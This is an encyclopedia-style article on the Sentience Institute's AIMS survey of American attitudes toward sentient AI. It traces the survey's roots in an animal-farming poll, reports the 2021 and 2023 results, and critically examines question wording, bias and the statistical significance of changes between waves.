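# The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey

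## The animal farming survey that AIMS was modeled on

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a repeated poll that asks US adults whether AI systems have minds, how people should treat them, and which developments and uses governments should ban. The Sentience Institute, a small nonprofit research group, has run it since 2021. Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis are its main authors, and Jamie Harris helped them design the first round. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the early results, AIMS produced the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI.

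Two terms recur throughout. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) defined sentience for its respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". By this definition, a dog that suffers in the cold is sentient, and a thermostat that registers the cold presumably is not. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society thinks matter morally. Most people include their family and neighbors and exclude stones, but people disagree about whether to include fish.

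The institute's stated mission since its founding in June 2017 has been to widen that circle. Ladak (2021) explained in *2021 End of Year Summary* that, because the subject was so broad, the staff started with farmed animals and added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020. In a fundraising appeal, the Sentience Institute (2022) described its main work that year as building the field of "digital minds" research. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, used that phrase for digital systems that appear to reason, feel or act as agents. The team had been polling Americans about animal farming for four years when it began polling them about AI in November 2021.

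### Polling Americans about farms

AIMS was modeled on the Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey, which covers attitudes to animal farming and to foods that might replace its products. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported the first wave, in which 1,094 US adults took part in October 2017. Further waves followed in 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025. Most questions show a statement, such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", and offer six answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", plus "no opinion".

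The polling company Ipsos supplied the respondents, using quotas (target numbers) for each age group, gender, region, ethnicity and income band so that the sample would roughly match the census. Anthis corrected for the remaining mismatch by weighting, or counting some people more than others. If a group makes up 12% of adults but only 8% of the sample, each of its members counts one and a half times. Weighting makes results less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move them. Anthis calculated a "design effect" of 1.438, which means the 1,094 answers are about as precise as 760 from an ideal random sample, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points either way.

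Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that assesses animal advocacy groups, pointed out that 46.3% of the 2,438 people who submitted answers failed a question that told them to select four dollars to show they were reading. The sample excluded these people. Quotas and weights cannot correct for this if the people who remained were unusual in some way the census does not measure.

Anthis also preregistered the survey, putting the methods and predictions in a public archive before the results came in. Each prediction was a range that the researchers thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. Of the 17 results, 13 fell inside their ranges, about as many as expected, and the other four all fell above theirs. More people than predicted supported bans on slaughterhouses and on animal farming, and more called factory farming one of the world's most important social issues. Anthis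 took this as a sign that the public was more opposed to animal farming than expected.

Another possible explanation is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which would also push agreement above predictions. The fourth miss was on a statement with the opposite slant, that eating animals or being vegetarian is a personal choice, though a miss of only half a point is weak evidence. A standard way to separate the two explanations is to reverse some of the statements and see whether people who agree with a ban also agree with its opposite. Anthis reversed few of them in 2017, to avoid confusing people, and acknowledged that this might have been a mistake. A later wave added a reversed item, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", which appears alongside the original in Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026).

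### The opposition index and its trend

Answers to single questions are noisy, so researchers often average several related ones into an index. AFT's main index is Animal Farming Opposition. *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) lists its five items: support for bans on factory farming, on slaughterhouses and on all animal farming, willingness to join a demonstration against factory farming, and discomfort with the way the food industry uses animals. The team grouped them using exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions whose answers rise and fall together. The results suggested that the five questions measure a common attitude. The method cannot show what that attitude is, or whether people would still hold it when faced with a real policy.

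The index does at least give plausible results. In the 2020 wave of 1,113 adults, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) found higher opposition among younger people, women and those on the political left. Vegetarians and vegans scored about a point and a half higher than comparable meat eaters on a seven-point scale, a large gap in the expected direction. In an experiment by Harris with about 1,500 people, those who read a short article about cultured meat or realistic plant-based meat opposed farming slightly less, by 0.17 points on the index, than those who read about something else.

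The table shows agreement with the three bans. As in the later AIMS survey, "agreement" means the share who chose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree" among those who gave an opinion.

| Statement | Predicted range, 2017 | Agreement, 2017 | Agreement, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban factory farming | 31–64% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Ban slaughterhouses | 15–42% | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| Ban animal farming | 4–30% | 32.5% | 38.8% |

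Excluding respondents who answered "no opinion" raises the support percentages somewhat. With them included, 2017 support was about 42% for banning factory farming, 43% for banning slaughterhouses and 30% for banning animal farming.

All three figures were higher in 2021, although the index rose between 2017 and 2019, fell in 2020 and then recovered. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022), which covers the 1,532 adults polled in the 2021 wave, reports that the index had gained 0.13 points since 2017, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.073). The trend across all four waves was even weaker. These results give little support to the idea that Americans turned against animal farming in those years. Anthis and Ladak (2025), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2021*, have since released the raw answers from 2023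 and 2025, bringing the total to 7,165 people over six waves.

### The dispute over slaughterhouses

The slaughterhouse figure met with the most disbelief. In a passage of the 2017 report that Animal Charity Evaluators quoted, Anthis suggested that advocates might succeed with stronger proposals than they were making. But more than nine in ten Americans regularly eat meat, which generally requires slaughterhouses.

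Norwood and Murray (2018), two researchers at Oklahoma State University, thought the number "frankly seemed outrageous" and checked it. In *Food Demand Survey*, they copied the institute's questions almost exactly into their own monthly poll of at least 1,000 people, and 47% supported the ban on slaughterhouses. They then asked those supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are turned into meat, and that people could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. About 73% said yes. Counting the other supporters as opposed still left about 34% of respondents in favor.

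Norwood and Murray considered even 34% an overestimate, because the question about the ban came after questions about matters such as discomfort with the food industry. A survey that opened by asking people to agree that meat is healthy would probably have produced different answers. They did not fault the institute for this, since every survey has to put its questions in some order. They concluded that neither a skewed sample nor a faulty method explained the result. Many Americans eat meat but dislike the idea of slaughterhouses, and what people say in surveys can contradict what they do. They added that surveys sometimes reveal more about the institutions people want than about how people behave as individuals.

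Animal Charity Evaluators, which disclosed that it had once employed Anthis, largely accepted this. Its review praised the census balancing, the preregistration and the open data, but a contradiction in the answers troubled the reviewers. Some 97.5% of respondents agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it, yet three questions later almost half supported a ban that would take most of that choice away. Part of the problem is that the statement combines two claims, and a person might resent being lectured about their diet and still want the law changed. The reviewers doubted that ignorance explained the contradiction, given the 73%. They thought it more likely that people gave answers they expected the researchers to approve of (social desirability bias), or that people's habits don't match their beliefs.

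The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks. *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a 2022 study by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and funders, noted that people can easily say "yes, I knew that" about something they have just endorsed. More than a quarter still admitted that they had agreed to a statement they had not understood, though few people enjoy admitting this.

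The study's larger objection was that direct replication, which repeats a survey with the same wording, shows only that the same procedure will give the same answer again. If the wording misleads people, it will mislead them every time. Finding out whether the public really supports a ban takes a conceptual replication, which measures the same attitude in a different way.

Rethink Priorities therefore rewrote the question. Respondents read that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal. They also read a definition of "slaughterhouse" and an argument from each side. Supporters said that killing animals is wrong and cannot be done humanely. Opponents said that people have a right to eat meat and that current practices are humane. The choices were "support", "oppose" and "don't know". In a sample of 2,698 Americans, weighted to resemble the population, 15.7% supported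 the ban and 67.7% opposed it.

A smaller experiment with 700 people tested whether requiring respondents to explain their answer affected support. Support was 7.9% among those who had to explain and 20.4% among those who did not. The margins of error overlap, so the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. Even the higher figure is less than half the 43% that the institute's 2017 wording produced, counting undecided respondents in both cases. Rethink Priorities concluded that answers to broad agree-disagree statements may be a poor guide to support for specific policies. Some respondents may be signaling that the present system is bad without wanting to abolish it. If only 16% would back a ban and two thirds would oppose it, campaigning for one could do advocates more harm than good.

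Anthis replied that no wording is neutral, and thought the new one leaned against the ban because it set the claim that killing animals is wrong against a right to eat meat. AFT's own two-sided question described some people as wanting to end animal farming and move to plant-based and cultured foods, to reduce harm to humans and animals, and others as wanting to keep the conventional meat that consumers are used to. The average answer in 2021 was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers meant more support for a ban. Anthis preferred simple statements partly because they match what readers imagine when they see a poll result, and argued that researchers should publish the exact wording next to the number. Anthis also thought the original surprise was still informative, because support had exceeded the expectations the researchers wrote down in advance. On balance, Anthis thought the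 evidence should move advocates toward more radical approaches than they would otherwise have taken.

Anthis is right that presenting arguments on both sides does not by itself eliminate support. But the rival question proposes only taking something away, without the replacement foods promised in AFT's version. The rival survey also changed the answer options and the source of respondents along with the wording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop from 43% to 16% comes from the arguments alone. An average of 4.12 also cannot be converted into a percentage of supporters.

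In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, voted to ban new slaughterhouses within the city. Rethink Priorities cited the vote but cautioned that the campaign for the ban objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby and did not oppose slaughterhouses elsewhere.

The 47% figure seems to measure accurately how many Americans will agree with a short, hostile statement about slaughterhouses, but to predict poorly how many would vote to close them. It may still be useful for tracking change, because if a question inflates support by about the same amount in every wave, the inflation doesn't affect the change between waves. One of Anthis's stated reasons for running the survey was to provide a baseline for such comparisons.

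### From farms to AI

The institute's staff reused many of these methods for AIMS. Ipsos again recruited the respondents, this time with education among the quotas. The statements had the same six answers plus "no opinion", and the authors again preregistered 80% ranges and computed agreement in the same way. Some of the statements are also similar. AFT includes the statement that factory farming is one of the most important social issues in the world today, and AIMS makes the same claim about the welfare of robots and AIs. Both surveys also include a statement about joining a public demonstration.

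How far AIMS was modeled on AFT is partly a matter of inference. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge one direct influence, in a note saying that their Pro-AS (artificial sentience) Activism index was "inspired by" the Animal Farming Opposition measure. The index averages responses to nine statements, including ones supporting legal rights, welfare standards, and a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. For other parts of the questionnaire, they shortened a published scale for judging whether machines have minds, adapted questions about threat from research on environmental dangers, and took the idea for their animal questions from a tracking poll by Faunalytics, an animal research group.

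The 2017 AFT survey asked its questions in a fixed order, which worried Norwood and Murray. AIMS instead shuffled most questions within each section.

The hardest part of adapting AFT was defining the subject, which had no precedent in the earlier survey. Everyone has some idea of what a cow is, and 87.3% of respondents in 2017 agreed that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do. A sentient AI may not exist, and people may picture very different things when they imagine one. Pauketat and colleagues therefore defined "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, existing now or in the future, which is broad enough to cover both a chess program and a digital copy of a human brain. They left "moral circle" and "welfare" undefined. They also added questions that would be odd to ask about livestock, such as whether any AI is already sentient, when one might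 be, and whether AIs are a danger to future generations.

Support for bans is also harder to interpret in AIMS. In AFT, support for any of the three bans counts as siding with the animals, but someone who wants to ban the development of sentient AI might want to spare such beings from suffering or might simply fear them. AIMS puts the sentient AI ban in a separate index, AS Caution, with bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, rather than in the index derived from the farm survey.

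## The 2021 survey: what was asked and what people answered

The first wave of AIMS ran online in November and December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. The survey had 86 questions, and 1,232 US adults took part.

### The questionnaire

Respondents first read definitions of "robots/AIs" and "sentience", which reappeared at the top of every page that used the terms. The examples of robots/AIs were "robots, virtual copies of human brains, or computer programs that solve problems". According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, the team kept the definitions short to spare respondents effort and left phrases such as "AI video game characters" to each person's interpretation. An attention check appeared midway through the survey, and anyone who failed it had to leave.

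The survey had six sections. The first two, in random order for each respondent, covered the moral consideration of AIs and their "social integration", which included how threatening AIs seem, whether they should be subservient, and how connected they are to humans. The survey then asked for forecasts about sentient AI, followed by questions about animals and the environment, and then about psychological tendencies such as seeing human qualities in machines. The remaining questions about respondents' backgrounds came last, to avoid reminding people of stereotypes about their group before they answered the other sections.

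Many of the questions were statements with the same six answers as in the farming survey, plus an unnumbered "no opinion" at the end. For the questions about minds, people rated the AIs of 2021 from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") on capacities such as having feelings. They also used a slider from 1 to 5 to rate how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI. To show how connected each kind is to humans, they chose between pairs of overlapping circles.

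Pauketat and colleagues averaged related items into indices. The table lists the main ones that deal with AI ("AS" stands for artificial sentience).

| Index | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| AS Caution | 3 | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." |
| Pro-AS Activism | 9 | "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs." |
| AS Treatment | 6 | "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect." |
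| Malevolence Protection | 3 | "It is right to protect sentient robots/AIs from vindictive or retaliatory punishment." |
| AI Moral Concern | 11 | How much moral concern to show for AI personal assistants (1–5) |
| Mind Perception | 4 | How far current robots/AIs are capable of "having feelings" (0–100) |
| Perceived Threat | 3 | "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people." |

### How precise the percentages are

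Ipsos had trouble finding enough people in some groups and could not fully balance the sample on categories such as income and education (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2022, in the published dataset, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021*). The team kept recruiting past its planned stopping point and advised anyone using the data to weight it.

Weighting produced a design effect of 1.308, which reduces the 1,232 respondents to an effective sample of 942. For a result near 50%, this raises the margin of error from about ±2.8 percentage points to about ±3.2. If 17% of respondents have no opinion and are excluded from the calculation, the effective sample falls to about 780 and the margin rises to ±3.5 points. These margins cover only random sampling error, and an unrepresentative panel or a misleading question could add much larger errors.

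### What people answered

The next table shows the share of people with an opinion who agreed with each statement. Most of the figures come from a summary by Pauketat and colleagues. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives the figures for blackmail and personal harm.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreement, 2021 |
|---|---|
| **Treatment of AIs** | |
| It is wrong to blackmail people by threatening robots/AIs they care about | 87.6% |
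| Protect sentient AIs from people who enjoy hurting them | 81.6% |
| Protect sentient AIs from retaliatory punishment | 75.8% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% |
| Damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 67.8% |
| Develop welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59.0% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48.3% |
| Grant legal rights to sentient AIs | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues today | 30.3% |
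| **Bans on development** | |
| Robot-human hybrids | 64.6% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63.4% |
| Sentience in AIs | 57.7% |
| **Threat and control** | |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80.1% |
| AIs may harm future generations | 69.2% |
| AIs may harm people in the USA | 64.5% |
| AIs may harm me personally | 50.7% |

Support was high for sparing sentient AIs from cruelty and fell as the proposals became more demanding. Three quarters agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only about half as many would grant them legal rights. Other research has found the same division. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* describes a 2020 study by Lima and colleagues in which online respondents tended to reject most of eleven possible rights for AIs and robots, including free speech and the right to enter contracts, but did not reject protection from cruel treatment. *Protecting sentient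 artificial intelligence* reports that surveys generally find that only a minority of Americans favor any legal rights for robots.

The moral circle result is harder to interpret because 48.3% is too close to half to show which side had the majority, and the survey did not define "moral circle". The 80.1% for subservience is also uncertain, since *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports 76.0% for the same item in the same wave. With either figure, many people must have agreed both that AIs should be subservient and that sentient ones deserve respect. These views are compatible, just as a person can respect a working dog and still expect it to obey.

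On average, people rated existing AIs 62.7 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 51.4 for being rational, but about 34 each for experiencing emotions and having feelings. When asked whether any existing robot or AI was sentient, 18.1% answered "yes".

Answers about the future depended heavily on the form of the question. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 34.8% said yes, 23.7% said no and 41.5% were not sure. Asked how likely this was within 100 years, people gave an average of 60%. Unsure people may have left their answers near the middle of the scale, so the two results differ less than they appear to. The median guess was that sentient AI would arrive in ten years, but that question had no "not sure" option, and the calculation left out people who thought it would never happen.

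The timeline question required people to enter "0" for "never" and "-1" for "already", as Pauketat and colleagues explained in their report on the next wave. Someone who thought sentient AI already existed could easily have typed 0, meaning zero years from now, and been counted among those who thought it impossible. The team swapped the codes in 2023.

Among the kinds of AI in the survey, exact digital copies of human brains received the most moral concern, averaging 3.33 out of 5, while video game characters averaged 2.46. People who owned AI devices showed no more moral consideration than others once the analysis accounted for their other characteristics. People who often read or watched material about AI, from science fiction to news and research papers, showed more on five of the six moral consideration indices. Pauketat and colleagues inferred that stories and information may shape opinion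 more than ownership does. However, people who already care about AI may also seek out more of such material, and a single survey cannot establish which came first.

### Where the "no opinion" answers went

Leaving out the "no opinion" answers makes support look broader than it was. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reported that 16.9% of respondents had no opinion on the proposed ban on AI sentience. The 57.7% support for the ban is a share of the remaining 83.1%, which makes it about 48% of all respondents. On legal rights, 14.5% had no opinion, so the 37.2% support falls to about 32% of all respondents.

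Both ways of counting are valid. Political polls often report "don't know" as a separate answer, which shows how many people are undecided. That number is informative in itself when the subject is as unfamiliar as sentient AI. On average, 17% of respondents had no opinion on the items about how to treat sentient AIs, compared with 4% on the items about animals.

For the indices, the team recoded agreement to run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with "no opinion" in the middle at 4. Someone who strongly agrees with one Perceived Threat item, somewhat disagrees with another and has no opinion on the third scores 7, 3 and 4, an average of 4.67. Pauketat and colleagues preferred this to dropping people with no opinion, which would have weakened the analysis and might have biased it if those people differ from everyone else. However, someone who has never thought about AI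 can get the same score as someone who has thought about it and is torn. Because the percentages leave out people with no opinion and the indices count them as neutral, the two can give different impressions of the same answers.

### Animals, the environment and vegans

The survey also asked about animals and the environment in two of the statements, one on the moral circle and one on welfare as a leading social issue. People favored both over AIs by a wide margin. Whether a statement named AIs, animals or the environment accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in answers about the moral circle and a third of the variation in answers about social importance. The 2021 report compares averages on the seven-point scale rather than percentages. In the 2023 wave, 90.8% of respondents agreed that animals deserve to be in the moral circle, 87.2% agreed that the environment does, and 44.6%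 agreed that sentient AIs do.

People who showed more concern for animals and the environment also tended to show more for AIs, and vegans scored higher than people with other diets. Pauketat and colleagues read this as possible "spillover", in which concern for one kind of being spreads to others. The link with veganism is at least suggestive of this, because veganism usually involves a sense of duty to animals but need not involve any view about machines.

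Spillover implies that one concern leads to the other, but the data show only that they occur together. A compassionate person might care about both from the start. Acquiescence, or a habit of choosing high numbers, would also make many of these measures correlate even if the attitudes were unrelated. It is less likely to explain the diet result, because being vegan is not a matter of agreeing with a statement. But vegans are a small part of the population, so a sample of this size would contain few of them.

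### What researchers and forecasters expected

Before the survey results were known, four researchers had written down ranges that they were 80% confident would contain each result, as Anthis had done for the farming survey. According to Pauketat, 53 of the 77 results (69%) fell inside the ranges, compared with the roughly 62 expected from well-calibrated predictions. Of the other 24, 18 were above the range and 6 were below. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* later described the predictions as well calibrated, with about 80% of results inside the ranges, which is higher than the original count.

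Some of the researchers' predictions were far off. They expected 7–20% of respondents to call AI welfare one of the most important social issues, but 30.3% did. They expected 53–80% to condemn blackmail involving robots, but 87.6% did.

In March 2022, before releasing the results, the team also asked users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, to predict the results for five of the questions. Between 30 and 47 people made a forecast for each question. The last column of the table includes everyone, even those without an opinion.

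| Question | Metaculus median | Result, those with an opinion | Result, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban developing AI sentience | 24.4% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| Legal rights for sentient AIs | 14.8% | 37.2% | 31.8% |
| AI welfare a top social issue | 3.7% | 30.3% | 26.7% |
| AIs may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% | 62.6% |
| AI could ever be sentient ("yes") | 38.6% | 34.8% | 34.8% |

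The forecasts for the first three items were far too low, whether or not undecided respondents are included. The forecast for harm to future generations was slightly too low by the survey's own measure and slightly too high if undecided respondents are included, so that item is little evidence either way.

Part of the surprise may come from the word "agreed". Forecasters were asked what percentage of US adults "agreed" with each statement, and some may have given lower numbers because they didn't expect "somewhat agree" to count. Two of the four researchers made their own predictions for "agree" and "strongly agree" only, and the report compares the results with the ranges of the other two. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap on AI welfare, where the result was eight times the forecast. A result can also exceed forecasts because the survey's method inflates agreement, as critics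 of the slaughterhouse figure had argued.

### Doubts about the wording

Pauketat and colleagues raised several of these doubts. People may have agreed out of habit (acquiescence), or because the questions were clearly about morality and one answer seemed more decent. Words such as "torture", "blackmail" and "respect" carry strong associations regardless of the subject. Asking many questions about sentient AI also implies that it is possible. People who think it impossible might still have tried to give sensible answers, and so might have favored protecting sentient AI they never expect to exist while opposing rights for any real machine.

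The team's main reply was that most people also called AIs a threat and wanted them subservient, which they would hardly have done if they were only trying to sound compassionate. People skeptical about sentient AI could choose "no opinion." The team had considered asking openly hypothetical questions, but thought people might understand a hypothetical differently from one year to the next, which would make comparisons over time unreliable.

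The first reply works better against the wish to look good than against acquiescence. Someone who agrees with every statement would agree that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans" as well as endorsing respect and protection. Better evidence against acquiescence is that agreement ranged from 30% to 88% across the statements, so people were clearly responding to what the statements said. If people had agreed merely out of habit, those who supported the bans would also have been more likely to support protecting AIs, but the two were unrelated.

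A later test gives a rough measure of acquiescence. In 2023 the team asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows down AI development, and also whether they opposed it. The results showed that 71.0% agreed that they supported it and 36.7% agreed that they opposed it, a total of 107.7%, when consistent answers would add up to about 100%. Splitting the excess evenly would put real support at about 67%, a modest correction. Acquiescence may be stronger on questions about the moral standing of machines, where fewer people have a settled view.

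The 2023 surveys also allow a rough test of the effect of the word "sentient", because one sample saw ten statements with it and another saw them without it. Agreement that AIs deserve respect was 71.1% with the word and 55.7% without it, and support for legal rights was 37.7% with it and 26.8% without it. For campaigns against exploitation, the difference was only 2.8 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The two samples also answered different surrounding questions, which may explain part of the differences.

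The effect is reassuring at face value, since people should care more about a being that can suffer. However, 60.7% called it wrong to torture robots/AIs even when the statement did not describe them as sentient. The word "torture" normally implies a victim who feels pain, so it may have led people to assume sentience, or they may simply object to the word. Agreement that torture is wrong is therefore weak evidence of concern for AIs in particular. The answers on legal rights are probably a better guide, because those questions don't mention torture.

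### Fear of AIs or concern for them

Support for a ban on developing AI sentience could come from either motive. The AS Caution index was partly inspired by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2021 called for a moratorium on artificial systems with conscious experience because they might suffer.

Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and moral consideration of sentient AIs, although one would be expected if most supporters shared Metzinger's motive. Caution rose with perceived threat, and people who felt threatened were also more inclined to want AIs to be subservient. More cautious people tended to predict that, in a future with many sentient AIs, the welfare of AIs would be a less important issue and advocacy for them less necessary. The team took this as a hint that people who are more cautious now would be less concerned about sentient AIs later. Predicting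 that society will neglect an issue doesn't mean wanting it to, but someone who cared about sentient AIs would have little reason to call advocacy for them unnecessary.

Answers to the other two items in the index also suggest unease. Respondents supported bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans more than the ban on AI sentience, and sparing machines from suffering is not an obvious reason to ban hybrids or enhanced humans.

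The correlation with concern for AIs could be near zero because two groups cancel out, one that wants the ban for the sake of AIs and another that does not care about them. The index also averages three bans, so support for the ban on sentience might follow a different pattern. No 2021 question covered supporters' reasons. Still, support is linked to perceived threat and not to concern for AIs, so fear or general unease probably explains more of the 57.7% than compassion does.

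Pauketat and colleagues noted that a ban on developing AI sentience had more support than a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. They suggested that advocates might get further with the first ban, though they acknowledged that people may not think "consent" applies to machines. But people who support the first ban mainly because they fear sentient AIs might do little to protect them if the ban failed and someone built them anyway.

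## The 2023 surveys: what changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the first AIMS wave. In April and May 2023, the team asked 1,169 US adults the same questions as in that wave, with one small change of wording. Between May and July, another 1,099 adults answered a supplement whose questions partly overlapped with those in the main survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the supplement as a one-time addition on AI risk, regulation and large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

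*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2021 and 2023 results together. It is a peer-reviewed paper for CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. An earlier version was titled *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024).

Each wave of AIMS recruits new respondents and excludes anyone who took part before, although the team calls the survey "longitudinal", a word that often means following the same people over time. So the results can show that the public as a whole answered differently in 2023, but not which people changed their minds or whether large shifts in opposite directions canceled out.

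Because the surveys used separate samples, a change in who took part can also look like a change in opinion. The 2023 sample matched the census much better than the first, with a design effect of 1.05 compared with 1.308, and had an effective sample size of 1,109. But the weights can't remove other differences between the two groups, such as how interested they were in technology.

### What rose and what did not

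In their report on the main 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by AIs than in 2021 and credited existing AIs with more mental capacity. People also reported seeing more stories and information about AI, and thought sentient AI was more likely to exist within 100 years.

The table compares some of the answers. Percentages for the four statements leave out people with no opinion.

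| Question | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AIs are capable of "having feelings" (0–100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| Moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.43 |
| Some existing robot or AI is sentient ("yes") | 18.1% | about 20% |
| Ban the development of AI sentience | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% |
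| Grant legal rights to sentient AIs | 37.2% | 37.7% |

The mental capacity questions asked about "current" AIs, which meant the AIs of 2021 in the first wave and those of 2023 in the second. Someone who gave a higher rating for analytical thinking in 2023 may simply have noticed that AIs had improved. Belief that some existing AI is sentient changed by only about two points, well within what chance could produce. In the supplement, only 10% thought that ChatGPT was sentient.

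The Sentience Institute's press release about the surveys, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, announced a significant increase in "moral concern". That claim depends on one measure, the AI Moral Concern index, which averages ratings for eleven kinds of AI. In the conference paper, Pauketat and colleagues report increases for ten of the eleven.

Average ratings rose for ten of the eleven kinds of AI, but the same people rated all eleven, so the increases are not independent evidence. If the 2023 sample happened to include more people who give high ratings, nearly all the averages would have risen. The increases were also small. Concern for digital brain copies, for example, rose by 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

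Agreement with the statements about how people should treat sentient AIs did not increase, however. It fell by almost four points on both respect and the moral circle, and support for welfare standards also declined. None of these declines was statistically significant, so they are poor evidence that people became less sympathetic. But they make it hard to say that the public became more willing to protect sentient AIs.

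Pauketat and colleagues saw a possible parallel with farmed animals. People may acknowledge that animals have feelings and interests without supporting laws to protect them, and the same could happen with AIs. A more mundane explanation is that the questions differ in form. The concern ratings name particular kinds of AI, some of them familiar, without describing them as sentient, while the statements are about sentient AIs in general. A person could feel a little more concern for a voice assistant in 2023 without becoming more supportive of legal rights for sentient AIs, which may not exist.

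The timing does not show that ChatGPT caused these changes, because there are only two points to compare and much else happened between them. The press release itself mentions the image generator Stable Diffusion and the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who suggested in 2022 that existing AIs might be sentient.

### How many of the changes are significant

The published accounts differ on how much changed. In the 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 questions and indices and found nine significant differences. The only mental capacity question they name is "thinking analytically", and the only one they name of the eleven kinds of AI is animal-like companion robots. The conference paper lists more differences.

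One reason may be the correction for multiple comparisons. If nothing had changed between the waves, 93 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about five "significant" results by chance. Both analyses therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are flukes. The standard procedure ranks the results by p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real change) and applies stricter limits to the smallest p-values. In the conference paper, the team accepted a rate of 10%, which is looser than the common choice of 5%.

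A looser threshold lets more results through, but it does not alter the p-values themselves, and at least one of those looks wrong. Take the rating for "having feelings", which rose by 2.8 points. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty (a standard error) of about 1.3 points for the difference between the two averages. Dividing the first number by the second gives a z-score:

z = (36.5 − 33.7) / 1.3 ≈ 2.2

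A z-score of 2.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, but the paper reports a p-value below 0.001, which would require a z-score of at least 3.3. The same calculation for "thinking analytically" gives a z-score of about 4 and a p-value below 0.0001, so this increase is statistically significant by any reasonable threshold.

The difference affects how many results count as significant. With 93 comparisons and a 10% false discovery rate, a p-value of 0.03 passes only if roughly 26 or more of the results have p-values at least that small. At a 5% rate, more than 50 would be needed. A p-value of 0.03 could therefore easily fail in the 2023 report, whereas one below 0.001 would probably pass in both.

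Several ordinary explanations don't account for the discrepancy. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes p-values larger, not smaller. Ignoring the precision lost through weighting would raise the z-score only to about 2.4. The team used regression models for these tests, and such models can detect smaller differences if they account for people's other characteristics. But reaching 3.3 would require cutting the uncertainty by about a third, and controlling for characteristics such as age and income is unlikely to do that. The choice of model might still be responsible, or the published p-value or the standard errors may be wrong. Pauketat and colleagues have put the raw answers and the analysis code online, so another researcher could find the cause by rerunning the test.

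Until someone does, the nine changes listed in the 2023 report are safer to rely on. They include the increase in perceived threat and the higher rating for analytical thinking. A general rise in moral concern for AIs is more doubtful, since the report lists only one of the eleven kinds of concern.

Support for the proposed ban on AI sentience rose by 3.8 points, but whether that increase counts as significant depends on the threshold. In the conference paper, it narrowly missed significance after the correction, though a rough check using only the percentages gives a z-score of about 1.6, which is not especially close. The Sentience Institute's press release listed support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies" among the significant increases, while the 2023 report describes the same trend as a change in raw scores that might not last. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect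 fell by the same 3.8 points, so if the rise in support for the ban counts as a trend, this fall should too.

### The same ban in two surveys

Respondents to the supplement and the main survey saw the same statement about banning AI sentience, but 69.5% supported it in the supplement, compared with 61.5% in the main survey. An eight-point gap between samples of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is twice as large as the change over the preceding year and a half.

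The most likely cause is the surrounding questions. In the main survey, people answered many questions about respect, cruelty and rights. The supplement began with risks, safety and the development of AI, and included statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Pauketat and colleagues included some of the same items in both surveys to compare answers given in a moral context with answers given in a context of risk. The supplement also ran slightly later, so news about AI in those weeks might have contributed.

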